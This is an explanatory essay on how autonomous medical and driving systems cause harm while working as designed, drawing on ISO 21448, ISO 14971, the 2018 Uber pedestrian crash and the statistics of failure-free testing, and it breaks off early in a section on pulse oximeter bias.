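# Medical systems that cause harm while working as designed: how to show that an autonomous clinical system's intended function is good enough for where it is used

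## How a medical system can be dangerous when nothing is broken

Autonomous medical systems are devices and programs that take over part of a clinical task, such as measuring a patient, interpreting the measurement or adjusting the treatment. They can harm a patient even when every component works and the software does exactly what its developers specified. The specification may have left something out, or the sensors and models may not be good enough for the conditions in which they are used. Engineers who study the safety of these systems have traditionally started with breakdowns, such as a failed sensor, a dead battery or an error in the code. Car makers call the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or inadequate performance "safety of the intended functionality", and they have had a full international standard for it since 2022. Medicine appears to have no equivalent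 standard, although its general rules on risk cover some of the same problems.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) give an example in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by giving fluid through a vein, and researchers have built software that reads the electronic patient record and recommends how much to give. Some of the fluid a patient loses never reaches the record because no instrument measures it. The software therefore works from an incomplete fluid balance and could recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see is already waterlogged. Habli, Lawton and Porter foresee this hazard but do not report an accident. It could arise without a failed sensor or a programming mistake, because the software's inputs never included what a doctor learns by looking at the patient.

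### Fault, failure and functional insufficiency

In *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, Elahi (2022) distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is an anomalous condition of a part, such as a cracked solder joint. A failure is the inability of a thing to achieve its purpose, which Elahi notes can happen without any faults.

For the cause behind a failure of that faultless sort, the car industry has a more exact term. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines safety of the intended functionality in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from "functional insufficiencies" of the intended functionality or its implementation. The intended functionality is simply what the specification requires the system to do. A functional insufficiency is either of two things:

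- An insufficiency of specification, where the requirements omit or misdescribe something the system will meet. One of ISO's examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put that sign in the specification.
- A performance insufficiency, where the requirements are right but a sensor, model or actuator cannot meet them in some conditions. A camera with too short a range is a simple case.

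An insufficiency can remain in a system for years without hurting anyone, until a particular circumstance in use, called a triggering condition, sets off a dangerous reaction. ISO describes an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a highway. The recognition software was always capable of that error, and the trigger is whatever about the sign and the car's approach to it caused the error. In the sepsis example, the insufficiency is the specification's reliance on a limited set of vital signs and laboratory results, and the trigger is a patient whose condition those measurements don't accurately reflect.

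A bad specification can be seen as another kind of fault, one caused by a person instead of a worn part. ISO accepts in the introduction to ISO 21448 that this reading is possible, but keeps the categories apart because the remedies differ. ISO 26262, the older car standard for malfunctions, assumes that the intended functionality is safe and controls departures from it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) trace that assumption to the origins of safety engineering around 1950, when the early methods concentrated on problems like loss of structural integrity, and they say the arrival of autonomy made engineers examine it. Duplicating components, the usual defence against breakdowns, does not correct a bad specification. itemis, a software company, points out that a second camera of the same type has the same weakness as the first. Similarly, a second copy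 of the sepsis program would recommend the same fluid.

### From a touched patient to a missed shock

An automated external defibrillator, the kind found on the walls of stations and offices, can fail to treat a patient even when its electrodes, battery and code are all sound. The device checks the heart's electrical signal for ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering in which the heart pumps almost no blood, and tells the user whether to press the shock button. Elahi, using an example device he names Vivio, lists bystanders touching the patient during this analysis as one cause of a missed rhythm. Their touch adds noise to the signal, so the software does not detect the fibrillation and the patient gets no shock.

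From this point on, medicine has its own terms, which ISO (2019) set out in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and kept it in force. The table joins the terms of the two standards into one chain.

| Term | Meaning | In the defibrillator example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The circumstance that sets off the dangerous reaction | A bystander touches the patient during the analysis |
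| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit in performance | The algorithm cannot find the rhythm under that much noise |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | No therapy |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people to a hazard | A patient in fibrillation receives no shock |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | The fibrillation persists, and the patient may die |

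The distinction between a hazard and a hazardous situation matters because whether the absence of a shock is dangerous depends on the patient. The same defibrillator would be right to withhold a shock from someone who had merely fainted. Insufficiencies are harder to classify than they appear in the table. If Vivio's written requirements had covered only patients whom nobody touches, one could equally well blame the specification, and real cases are often open to the same dispute. Touching the patient is misuse, because the device's voice prompts instruct people to stand clear, but anyone could predict it of a frightened crowd. Both standards require developers to account for such behaviour, and ISO 21448 treats it as a possible trigger.

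ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In his tables for an example defibrillator, Elahi assumes a probability of 1 in 100,000 that a fibrillating patient gets no shock because of "insufficient detection sensitivity". He puts the chance that this ends in death at 0.85, in permanent impairment at 0.10, and in a lesser but still major injury at 0.05. The risk of death from this cause is therefore 0.85 times 1 in 100,000, or 8.5 in a million. This is a residual risk, which remains after the manufacturer has put its protective measures in place. Nine other causes, including a dead battery, a broken solder joint and a user who presses the wrong button, lead to the same hazard, and the ten together give a risk of death of about 42.5 in a million. So a fifth of the example device's risk of a fatal missed shock comes from a detector that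 works as built but is not sensitive enough. These figures are illustrative, and for a real device somebody would have to show where the 1 in 100,000 came from.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, covers harm that occurs without a fault. Clause 5.4 requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards "in both normal and fault conditions", and a working defibrillator used by a bystander is a normal condition in that sense. *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*, from the training company Medical Device HQ, contrasts this requirement with failure modes and effects analysis, a common technique in which engineers go through a design item by item and work out how each could fail. According to the guide, that technique covers only fault conditions and cannot satisfy the standard alone. Elahi's worked tables qualify this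 a little, since the bystanders appear in such an analysis. An engineer who thinks of a cause that involves no fault can still write it on the form. But the same form puts "algorithm deficiency" and "implementation defects" on a single line, so it does not separate a design that is not good enough from one that was coded wrongly.

Clause 5.4 of ISO 14971 is weak because it covers only "known and foreseeable" hazards. Other parts of the standard go somewhat further. Once the product is on the market, the manufacturer must keep reviewing information for previously unrecognised hazards, and where no one can estimate a probability, it must at least list the possible consequences. The standard lets each manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk. ISO 14971 lacks the vocabulary of insufficiencies and triggers used in ISO 21448, the car standard, and its process for finding them, although a companion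 document, ISO/TS 24971-2, now deals with machine learning.

### What "autonomous" means for a medical device

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Its technical report TR 60601-4-1 defines a "degree of autonomy" for medical electrical equipment, gives manufacturers a method for determining it, and has a separate clause on how it relates to risk. The report also distinguishes medical robots from other equipment that has some autonomy. An annex covers physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures the patient and adjusts the treatment from the measurement without a person confirming each step. On this view, a bedside pump that works this way can be more autonomous than a robot arm that a surgeon steers.

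ISO defines levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, by who controls the vehicle's motion, who monitors the surroundings and responds, and who takes over when the system reaches its limits. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road. At level 4, the car does all three tasks within a limited domain. Clinical systems can be compared in the same way. A hospital alarm monitors the patient and leaves treatment to the staff, a treatment recommender also proposes a dose, and a closed-loop insulin system delivers the dose as well.

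Having a person confirm each step lowers the degree of autonomy, but Habli and colleagues dispute that it shrinks the safety problem in proportion. They argue that a clinician who receives a recommendation must either take the time to form an independent opinion, in which case the software adds little, or accept the advice blindly. It also becomes impossible to vouch for the software in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician. Their dilemma is probably too stark. A doctor can check some advice at a glance, because a waterlogged patient is visible from the end of the bed, but other advice can't be checked by looking. The value of a human check depends on whether the person has information that the software lacks, and the time to use it. The same applies to abstention, where a system declines to decide and hands the case to a person.

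### The operating domain and the safety case

A claim that a system is safe needs to state the conditions it covers. For automated cars, these conditions are called the operational design domain, which ISO defines as the specific conditions under which developers designed the system to function. They can concern place, time or environment, and they include the state of the system itself, such as the car's speed and what its sensors can perceive. The equivalent for a medical system is its operating domain, which is the set of patients, settings, inputs and conditions that its makers state it is meant for.

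ISO 14971 covers much of this under intended use, which is the use the manufacturer describes in its specifications, instructions and other information. Typical elements are the medical indication, patient population, part of the body, user, environment and operating principle. Van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, explains in the white paper *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that a clear intended use helps to set the boundaries of correct use, and that anything beyond them is misuse. However, ISO's list of typical elements does not mention the quality or origin of incoming data, which for software matter as much as the patient's age. Vivio's labelling excludes small children, and a full operating domain would also state how much signal noise the algorithm can tolerate.

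Developers then have to argue that the system is safe enough inside the boundary. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to explain why the definition includes the setting. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so limits on its force matter most. On a factory floor, it would probably endanger mainly the technicians who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin. A general safety case for the robot would therefore be of little use in either place.

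For the defibrillator, the main claim in such a case might be that the device misses fibrillation in fewer than a stated fraction of adult cardiac arrests in public places. Narrower claims, each with its own tests, would support it. These would cover the device's accuracy on clean signals, its accuracy on signals with noise from someone touching the patient, and how often real users obey the instruction to stand clear. Writing the case down is useful whatever the verdict, because it exposes unnoticed assumptions and gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

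Habli and his co-authors doubt that a safety case written once, before deployment, is enough for clinical artificial intelligence. They argue that even developers and clinicians only partly understand the intended function, so no concrete specification can fully represent it, and it is much harder to show that the specified function is safe in every clinical scenario it will meet. They also expect the software to change the clinical practice around it, which undermines assumptions in the safety case. They want developers to keep revising safety cases using data from actual use. That seems right, but someone still has to decide whether to expose the first patients to the system before those data exist.

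### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a system may meet into four groups, according to whether anyone has identified the situation and whether the system behaves dangerously in it. An adult in fibrillation, with the pads well attached and nobody touching, is a known scenario without a hazard, which ordinary testing can confirm. The bystander's hand is a known hazardous scenario, so developers can do something about it. In Elahi's example, they add a noise detector and have the device repeat its spoken command to stand clear. The repeated command lowers Elahi's priority score, the product of ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, from 45 to 30. The severity rating stays at its maximum because a missed shock is as deadly as before. Unknown scenarios without a hazard are situations that nobody foresaw but in which the device happens to work.

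The unknown hazardous scenarios are the hard group because engineers cannot test for a situation that no one has described, estimate its probability or warn users about it. Systematic analysis can lengthen the list of known hazards, but it cannot show when the list is complete. Some scenarios are unknown only to the developers. For example, the waterlogged patient might well surprise a programmer who had only worked with the database, though the case would be familiar to any intensive-care doctor. Developers can find some of these scenarios by consulting people with the relevant experience. The rest will appear only in use, or in testing that resembles use closely enough.

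ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report on testing driver assistance and automated driving, describes the goal of the car standard in two parts. Developers should prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios, and they should show that the likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is sufficiently low. The second part is a claim about frequency, so the direct way to support it is to run the system many times and count how often such scenarios occur.

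### What a run without failures can prove

ISO's example validation targets include an endurance run of a set number of hours with no hazardous behaviour. A clean run is useful because it gives evidence about dangers nobody has identified, since a frequent one would probably have appeared. Simple probability determines how much a clean run proves.

Suppose that a system fails in any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run counts against high values of p. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

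p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. With n = 300, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a system that fails about once in every hundred uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If Elahi's 1 in 100,000 is a rate per use on a patient in fibrillation, a developer would need about 300,000 such patients to demonstrate it through failure-free trials alone.

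This is the best case, and it holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Three hundred readings from ten patients are not 300 independent trials, because anything unusual about one patient recurs in all of that patient's readings.

Unrepresentative test cases are a bigger problem. If only 30 of the 300 trials involved some group of patients, the bound for that group is 9.5%, even if the overall result looks reassuring. If the trials left the group out entirely, there is no bound for it. The same problem arises when a hospital's patients or equipment differ from those in the test, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Because a trigger is a particular circumstance, a test set that leaves it out will never reveal the failure it causes.

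The bound also applies only to the software version that went through the 300 trials. After an update, the count strictly restarts at zero unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the tested behaviour.

Finally, the formula includes only the failures that someone noticed. Counting one overlooked failure among the 300 would have raised the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, finding none in 300 supports a bound of about 2%. Failures are especially easy to miss in medicine, because bad advice can make a very ill patient worse without anyone tracing the decline back to it.

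## A driverless test car that was not designed to expect a pedestrian

An automated car records what its sensors detect and how its software responds, so after a crash investigators can often see where the design fell short. Few medical accidents leave such a detailed record. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 controlled by experimental driving software that Uber had developed and installed. An Uber employee was at the wheel as a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

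The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The woman was crossing from the central median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, which was early enough for the car to stop. From then on, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

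| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
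| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which were the evidence that the object was moving across the road. It then predicted either that the object would stay still or that it was a vehicle or bicycle that would stay in its own lane. In both cases, the object appeared to be out of the Volvo's way.

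Uber's software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB at one point attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk too, but its description of the design suggests two separate weaknesses, one in recognising people and the other in predicting where they would go.

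At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had programmed the car to hold back its braking for one second in such cases, while the software checked that the hazard was real or the safety driver took over, because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The safety driver got no warning when this second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Since it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

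Removing the one-second delay alone might not have saved her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If the car had started braking at once within Uber's limits, its braking force would still have been building up when it reached her, and it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised its limit on the rate of build-up to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties in mph by the same calculation. By 1.2 seconds before impact, classification and prediction errors in the previous four seconds had already removed most of the chance to avoid the crash.

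The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

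### Specification, performance and people

Sorting the causes into the categories of ISO 21448, the car makers' standard on functional insufficiencies, gives a rather different account from naming a single probable cause.

| Cause | Category |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Specification |
| A change of class discarded the object's earlier positions | Specification |
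| The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian | Performance |
| The car held back its braking for a second, and would not brake hard merely to soften a collision | Specification |
| Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving | Specification and organisational |
| The safety driver was watching her phone | Human |
| Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the cabin videos | Organisational |

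Some of these labels are debatable. The rule about discarding positions would have done no harm with a perfect classifier, so one could also count it as a flaw that only the classifier's poor performance exposed. But the NTSB expects any developer to anticipate and plan for errors in identifying objects, and a specification that works only with a perfect classifier is a poor one.

Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever its own system was active, a reasonable engineering decision that removed a protection. The two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked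 ideally. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The human and organisational causes are also connected, because Uber's plan for emergencies depended on the driver noticing when something went wrong. People tend to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails. This is called automation complacency, and the NTSB cites research showing that it gets worse as the system gets more reliable. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control.

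### The ISO 21448 process applied to the crash

ISO issued a preliminary version of its standard in 2019, after the crash, so Uber could not have followed it. The standard's process still helps to find the points at which somebody should have asked about pedestrians outside crosswalks. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, summarise that process clause by clause.

Developers first specify the function, including the car's operating domain and driving policy. Uber restricted its Tempe tests to mapped routes and a maximum of 45 mph, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. These limits covered the road and the weather but not what people on the road might do, and Uber's software made too little provision for that. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, mention a lack of standardised conditions for specifying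 what an automated car should do, which makes such omissions easier. This one should have been easy to notice, though, because the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, alongside signs telling people not to cross there.

Developers next identify hazards, without yet looking for their causes, and rate each one by its severity, how often people would be exposed to it and how well someone could still control the situation. They also set the criteria for acceptable risk at this point. A car that fails to brake for a person at 45 mph is a severe hazard, so the rating for control matters a great deal. The hazard would have looked manageable if Uber had assumed an attentive safety driver, but an honest rating would have had to reflect how its drivers actually behaved. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, and it checked the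 videos only occasionally.

Analysts then look for the functional insufficiencies behind each hazard and the conditions that trigger them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think the standard gives too little guidance about time at this step. In their view, a single wrong output is seldom dangerous, because the car can brake harder a moment later, so analysts should look for harmful sequences of errors. The crash fits this view well, because mistaking the woman for a vehicle once would have mattered little if the software had kept her earlier positions. The repeated switching between classifications, combined with the rule about discarding positions, hid her movement until 1.2 seconds before the impact. A test that scored the classifier one image at a time could easily have missed this problem.

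If the risk is too high, developers modify the function and repeat the analysis. Uber did this after the crash. It changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. It also removed the one-second delay and worked with Volvo to keep both braking systems active. It put a second person back in each car and, when testing resumed, stayed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Restricting where and how fast a system operates is often the quickest protection, though it makes the system less useful.

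The next step is to test the system in known scenarios. Uber ran a later version of its software in a simulation of the crash. The software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to prevent it. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected the behaviour that killed her, but we can infer little from it about how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

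Even a narrow claim of this kind takes a lot of work to support. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. They deliberately chose a minimal operating domain, but the method they followed still required 34 separate pieces of evidence. They also found that simulated training images were a particularly weak source of negative examples (things the brake should ignore). They say ISO 21448 leaves each developer to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

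After dealing with the known scenarios, developers search for unknown ones, mostly by driving under varied conditions. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The crash is a poor example of an unknown scenario, because many people at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. But Uber had not required the software to handle them, and more driving would not necessarily have corrected that.

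Finally, developers judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Once the car is in use, they keep watching for problems that would require them to return to an earlier step. Uber's cars had a tablet on which the safety driver could mark an unusual action by the software or a hazardous takeover. Every takeover for a person crossing between junctions was therefore a chance to notice, before anyone got hurt, that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians there. But Uber had no safety division to take responsibility for a pattern of such takeovers, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

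### How much driving it takes

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, but it does not give the numbers they would need to do so. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but does not state the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

One approach uses existing accident rates to set a limit on dangerous behaviour. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how the 2019 version of the standard does this for an automatic emergency brake. Engineers take the rate of rear-end collisions in cars without the brake, require dangerous behaviour by the brake to be rarer than that, and work out how many kilometres of data they need to show that it is.

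Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, did a similar calculation for whole cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as an independent trial, the formula for a run without failures gives the number of miles n that a fleet must drive without a death in order to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher:

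(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If every trip was a full lap, the 50,000 trips round Uber's route total roughly 560,000 miles, or about 0.2% of that distance. Ordinary human drivers would have had less than a 1% chance of causing a death over those miles, so a record without deaths would have been almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

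The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, since about three would be expected. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about one time in four. A single death therefore means that the developer needs many more miles to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that the fleet is less safe.

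Driverless cars have since driven enough miles to provide evidence about less severe crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. They reported about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence of a benefit, even considering that the researchers work for Waymo. The distance is too short to establish the death rate, because average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that many miles. A system with a low overall crash rate can also still handle particular situations badly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

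Developers can reduce the mileage by testing identified scenarios directly instead of waiting to meet them. But according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), triggering conditions may have a heavy tail, with a very large number of types that are each very rare. Finding enough of these types could cost more than any developer can afford, even one that has dealt with every known hazard.

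Risk calculations can also go wrong when they multiply the chance of a triggering condition by the chance that someone is in harm's way. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the two are generally not independent. In Tempe, a person walking across the road between junctions both set off the prediction error and was in danger from it, so multiplying the two chances as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

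### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A different method estimates how much of the unknown remains. It is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. Suppose that test cars have 10,000 independent encounters and that engineers sort these by the type of triggering condition. Some types turn up hundreds of times, and 12 types turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter brings a type nobody has seen is the number of types seen once, divided by the number of encounters:

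12 / 10,000 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

This is about one encounter in 830. Types already seen can provide information about types not yet seen. Suppose the engineers had set aside one randomly chosen encounter and looked at it last. Its type would have been new to them only if it appeared nowhere else in the data, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 encounters.

The algebra gives nearly the same result. If type i has probability p_i, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n encounters, divided by n, is the sum over all types of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). The average chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Each term in the second sum has an extra factor of (1 − p_i), which is close to 1 for rare types.

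The estimate is quite uncertain because a count of 12 is small. By the usual rule for counts of rare events, the underlying average is plausibly between about 6 and 21, so the chance of a new type is between roughly 0.06% and 0.21%.

The calculation also doesn't measure severity, because it uses only how often each type occurred. All 12 of the rare types might have been harmless, such as a plastic bag that made the car slow down, and the next new type could still kill somebody. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each type by its consequences, which helps with types that someone has described but rarely seen. Nobody can weight a type that no one has thought of, so a developer would need a separate argument about the worst outcome, for example that the car drives slowly enough for most collisions to be survivable.

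The estimate also depends heavily on how finely the engineers divide the types. In a dataset of body movements, Pal and colleagues started with 14 activities and got 78 types after also sorting by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. Finer categories generally produce more types that occur only once, and so a higher estimate. Uber's fleet must have passed a great many pedestrians, but probably far fewer people pushing bicycles across several lanes at night. If the categories came from the software, the woman in Tempe would not have counted as a new type, because the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, all of which it had recorded before.

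### Is risk too narrow a measure of safety?

All these calculations assume that safety means a low enough probability of harm, weighted by its severity. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this definition is too narrow for a machine that has no human driver to handle what its design does not cover. They raise several objections to the definitions of safety and risk that ISO 21448 takes from the older ISO 26262.

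A driverless car can also cause harm without crashing. When a robotaxi's software cannot determine how to proceed, the car may stop in its lane, which lowers its own risk of a collision. In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis sometimes got in the way of emergency crews. The fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to an injury, but any of them could have delayed help.

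They also object to adding up harm without regard to who suffers it. If automated cars halved total road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed, many people would reasonably find the cars unacceptable. Similarly, a car that rolls slowly through stop signs might in theory prevent some rear-end collisions, but it would still break the law every time.

Koopman and Widen's third complaint is that ISO 21448, though it requires monitoring after release, presumes that developers can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before release. That may be impossible when there is a heavy tail of rare hazards. A car without a driver must also recognise when it has left its operating domain, a judgement that older standards could leave to a person.

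Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Others might limit the risk to a particular group or forbid certain behaviour outright. Defenders of the present definitions could reply that under ISO 26262 a risk is already unreasonable if it violates "valid societal moral concepts", which is broad enough to cover most of these examples. Koopman and Widen expect companies to prefer whichever reading costs them least, and they are probably right. Their proposal is also difficult to apply, since somebody must decide which constraints count and what to do when two of them conflict. The Tempe crash doesn't require a new definition, because a pedestrian's death is harm under all of them and the failure was not analysing a foreseeable cause of it.

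UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, partly addresses this problem. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and covers the total risk as well as the risk from each hazard. It counts damage to property and the environment as losses, along with injuries to people and animals. Because developers may still be quite uncertain about the risk when they release a vehicle, the standard says they must choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the safety case hold in practice, and use what they learn to revise the design.

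For Uber, such an indicator might have been the number of times per thousand miles that a safety driver took over because of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. If the safety case had assumed that the software could handle pedestrians, regular takeovers would have contradicted that assumption months before the crash. A second indicator could have been how long safety drivers looked away from the road, measured with cameras already in the cars. Neither would have cost much. Someone has to think of the right indicator, though, so the method works best for assumptions that developers know they are making. UL 4600 includes long lists of prompts to help with this, but it leaves whoever writes each safety case to define what "safe" means.

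### What carries over to patients

The early steps of ISO 21448 apply to medical systems with little change. A developer can specify which patients and inputs a system is for, list the ways its normal behaviour could hurt someone, and ask what would trigger each one. Nurses and doctors, like Uber's safety drivers, see how the system behaves in use, so a hospital needs some way of turning what they see into requirements.

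Clinical systems can also be rated on how well a person could control the situation, and raters face the same temptation to assume that the person is ideal. A clinician who has accepted a system's advice hundreds of times without a problem is likely to check it less carefully.

Testing known scenarios is harder with patients than with cars. Uber could rerun the crash with new software because the woman's path was on record and the effect of braking on a car's speed is simple physics. If a program recommends a different dose from the one a patient received, no record shows how that patient would have responded to it. Developers can simulate the response, but the result is only as reliable as their model of the body. They also cannot deliberately expose a sick person to a suspected trigger the way Thatcham Research sent a dummy across a test track.

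The search for unknown scenarios is the hardest part to apply to medicine. Kalra and Paddock could measure exposure in miles and compare the result with a well-recorded death rate for human drivers. Medicine has no single unit of exposure that works for a glucose reading, a chest X-ray and an operation, and doctors' error rates are unknown for many clinical decisions. The Good–Turing estimate requires independent encounters, but hospitals see the same patients repeatedly. It also works only if somebody notices that a case was unusual.

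Some protections used in testing driverless cars have no direct equivalent in medicine. The people of Tempe lost nothing when Uber halted its tests and later resumed them at 25 mph on a one-mile loop, but withdrawing or restricting a treatment can harm the patients who need it. A car that reaches the limits of its operating domain can often pull over. A patient in the middle of an infusion or an operation still needs care, so a medical system that abstains is safe only if someone competent is ready to take over. The woman crossing North Mill Avenue had no choice about the risk she bore, whereas a patient usually stands to benefit from a medical system and can often be asked for consent.

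## Pulse oximeters that read too high on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Doctors can check it against a co-oximeter, a more accurate laboratory machine that measures the same quantity in a sample of arterial blood. These comparisons suggest that many oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same true oxygen level, even though nothing in the device is broken. A reading that is too high can hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen, and a machine that adjusts a patient's oxygen from that reading will give too little.

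### How two colours of light become a percentage

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that has oxygen attached. Most healthy people have a saturation above 95%. An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much of each comes out. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light and less of the infrared than haemoglobin with oxygen does.

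Skin, bone and veins absorb a fairly steady amount of light, but each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through dips with the pulse. The device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part for each colour, and then compares the two colours:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

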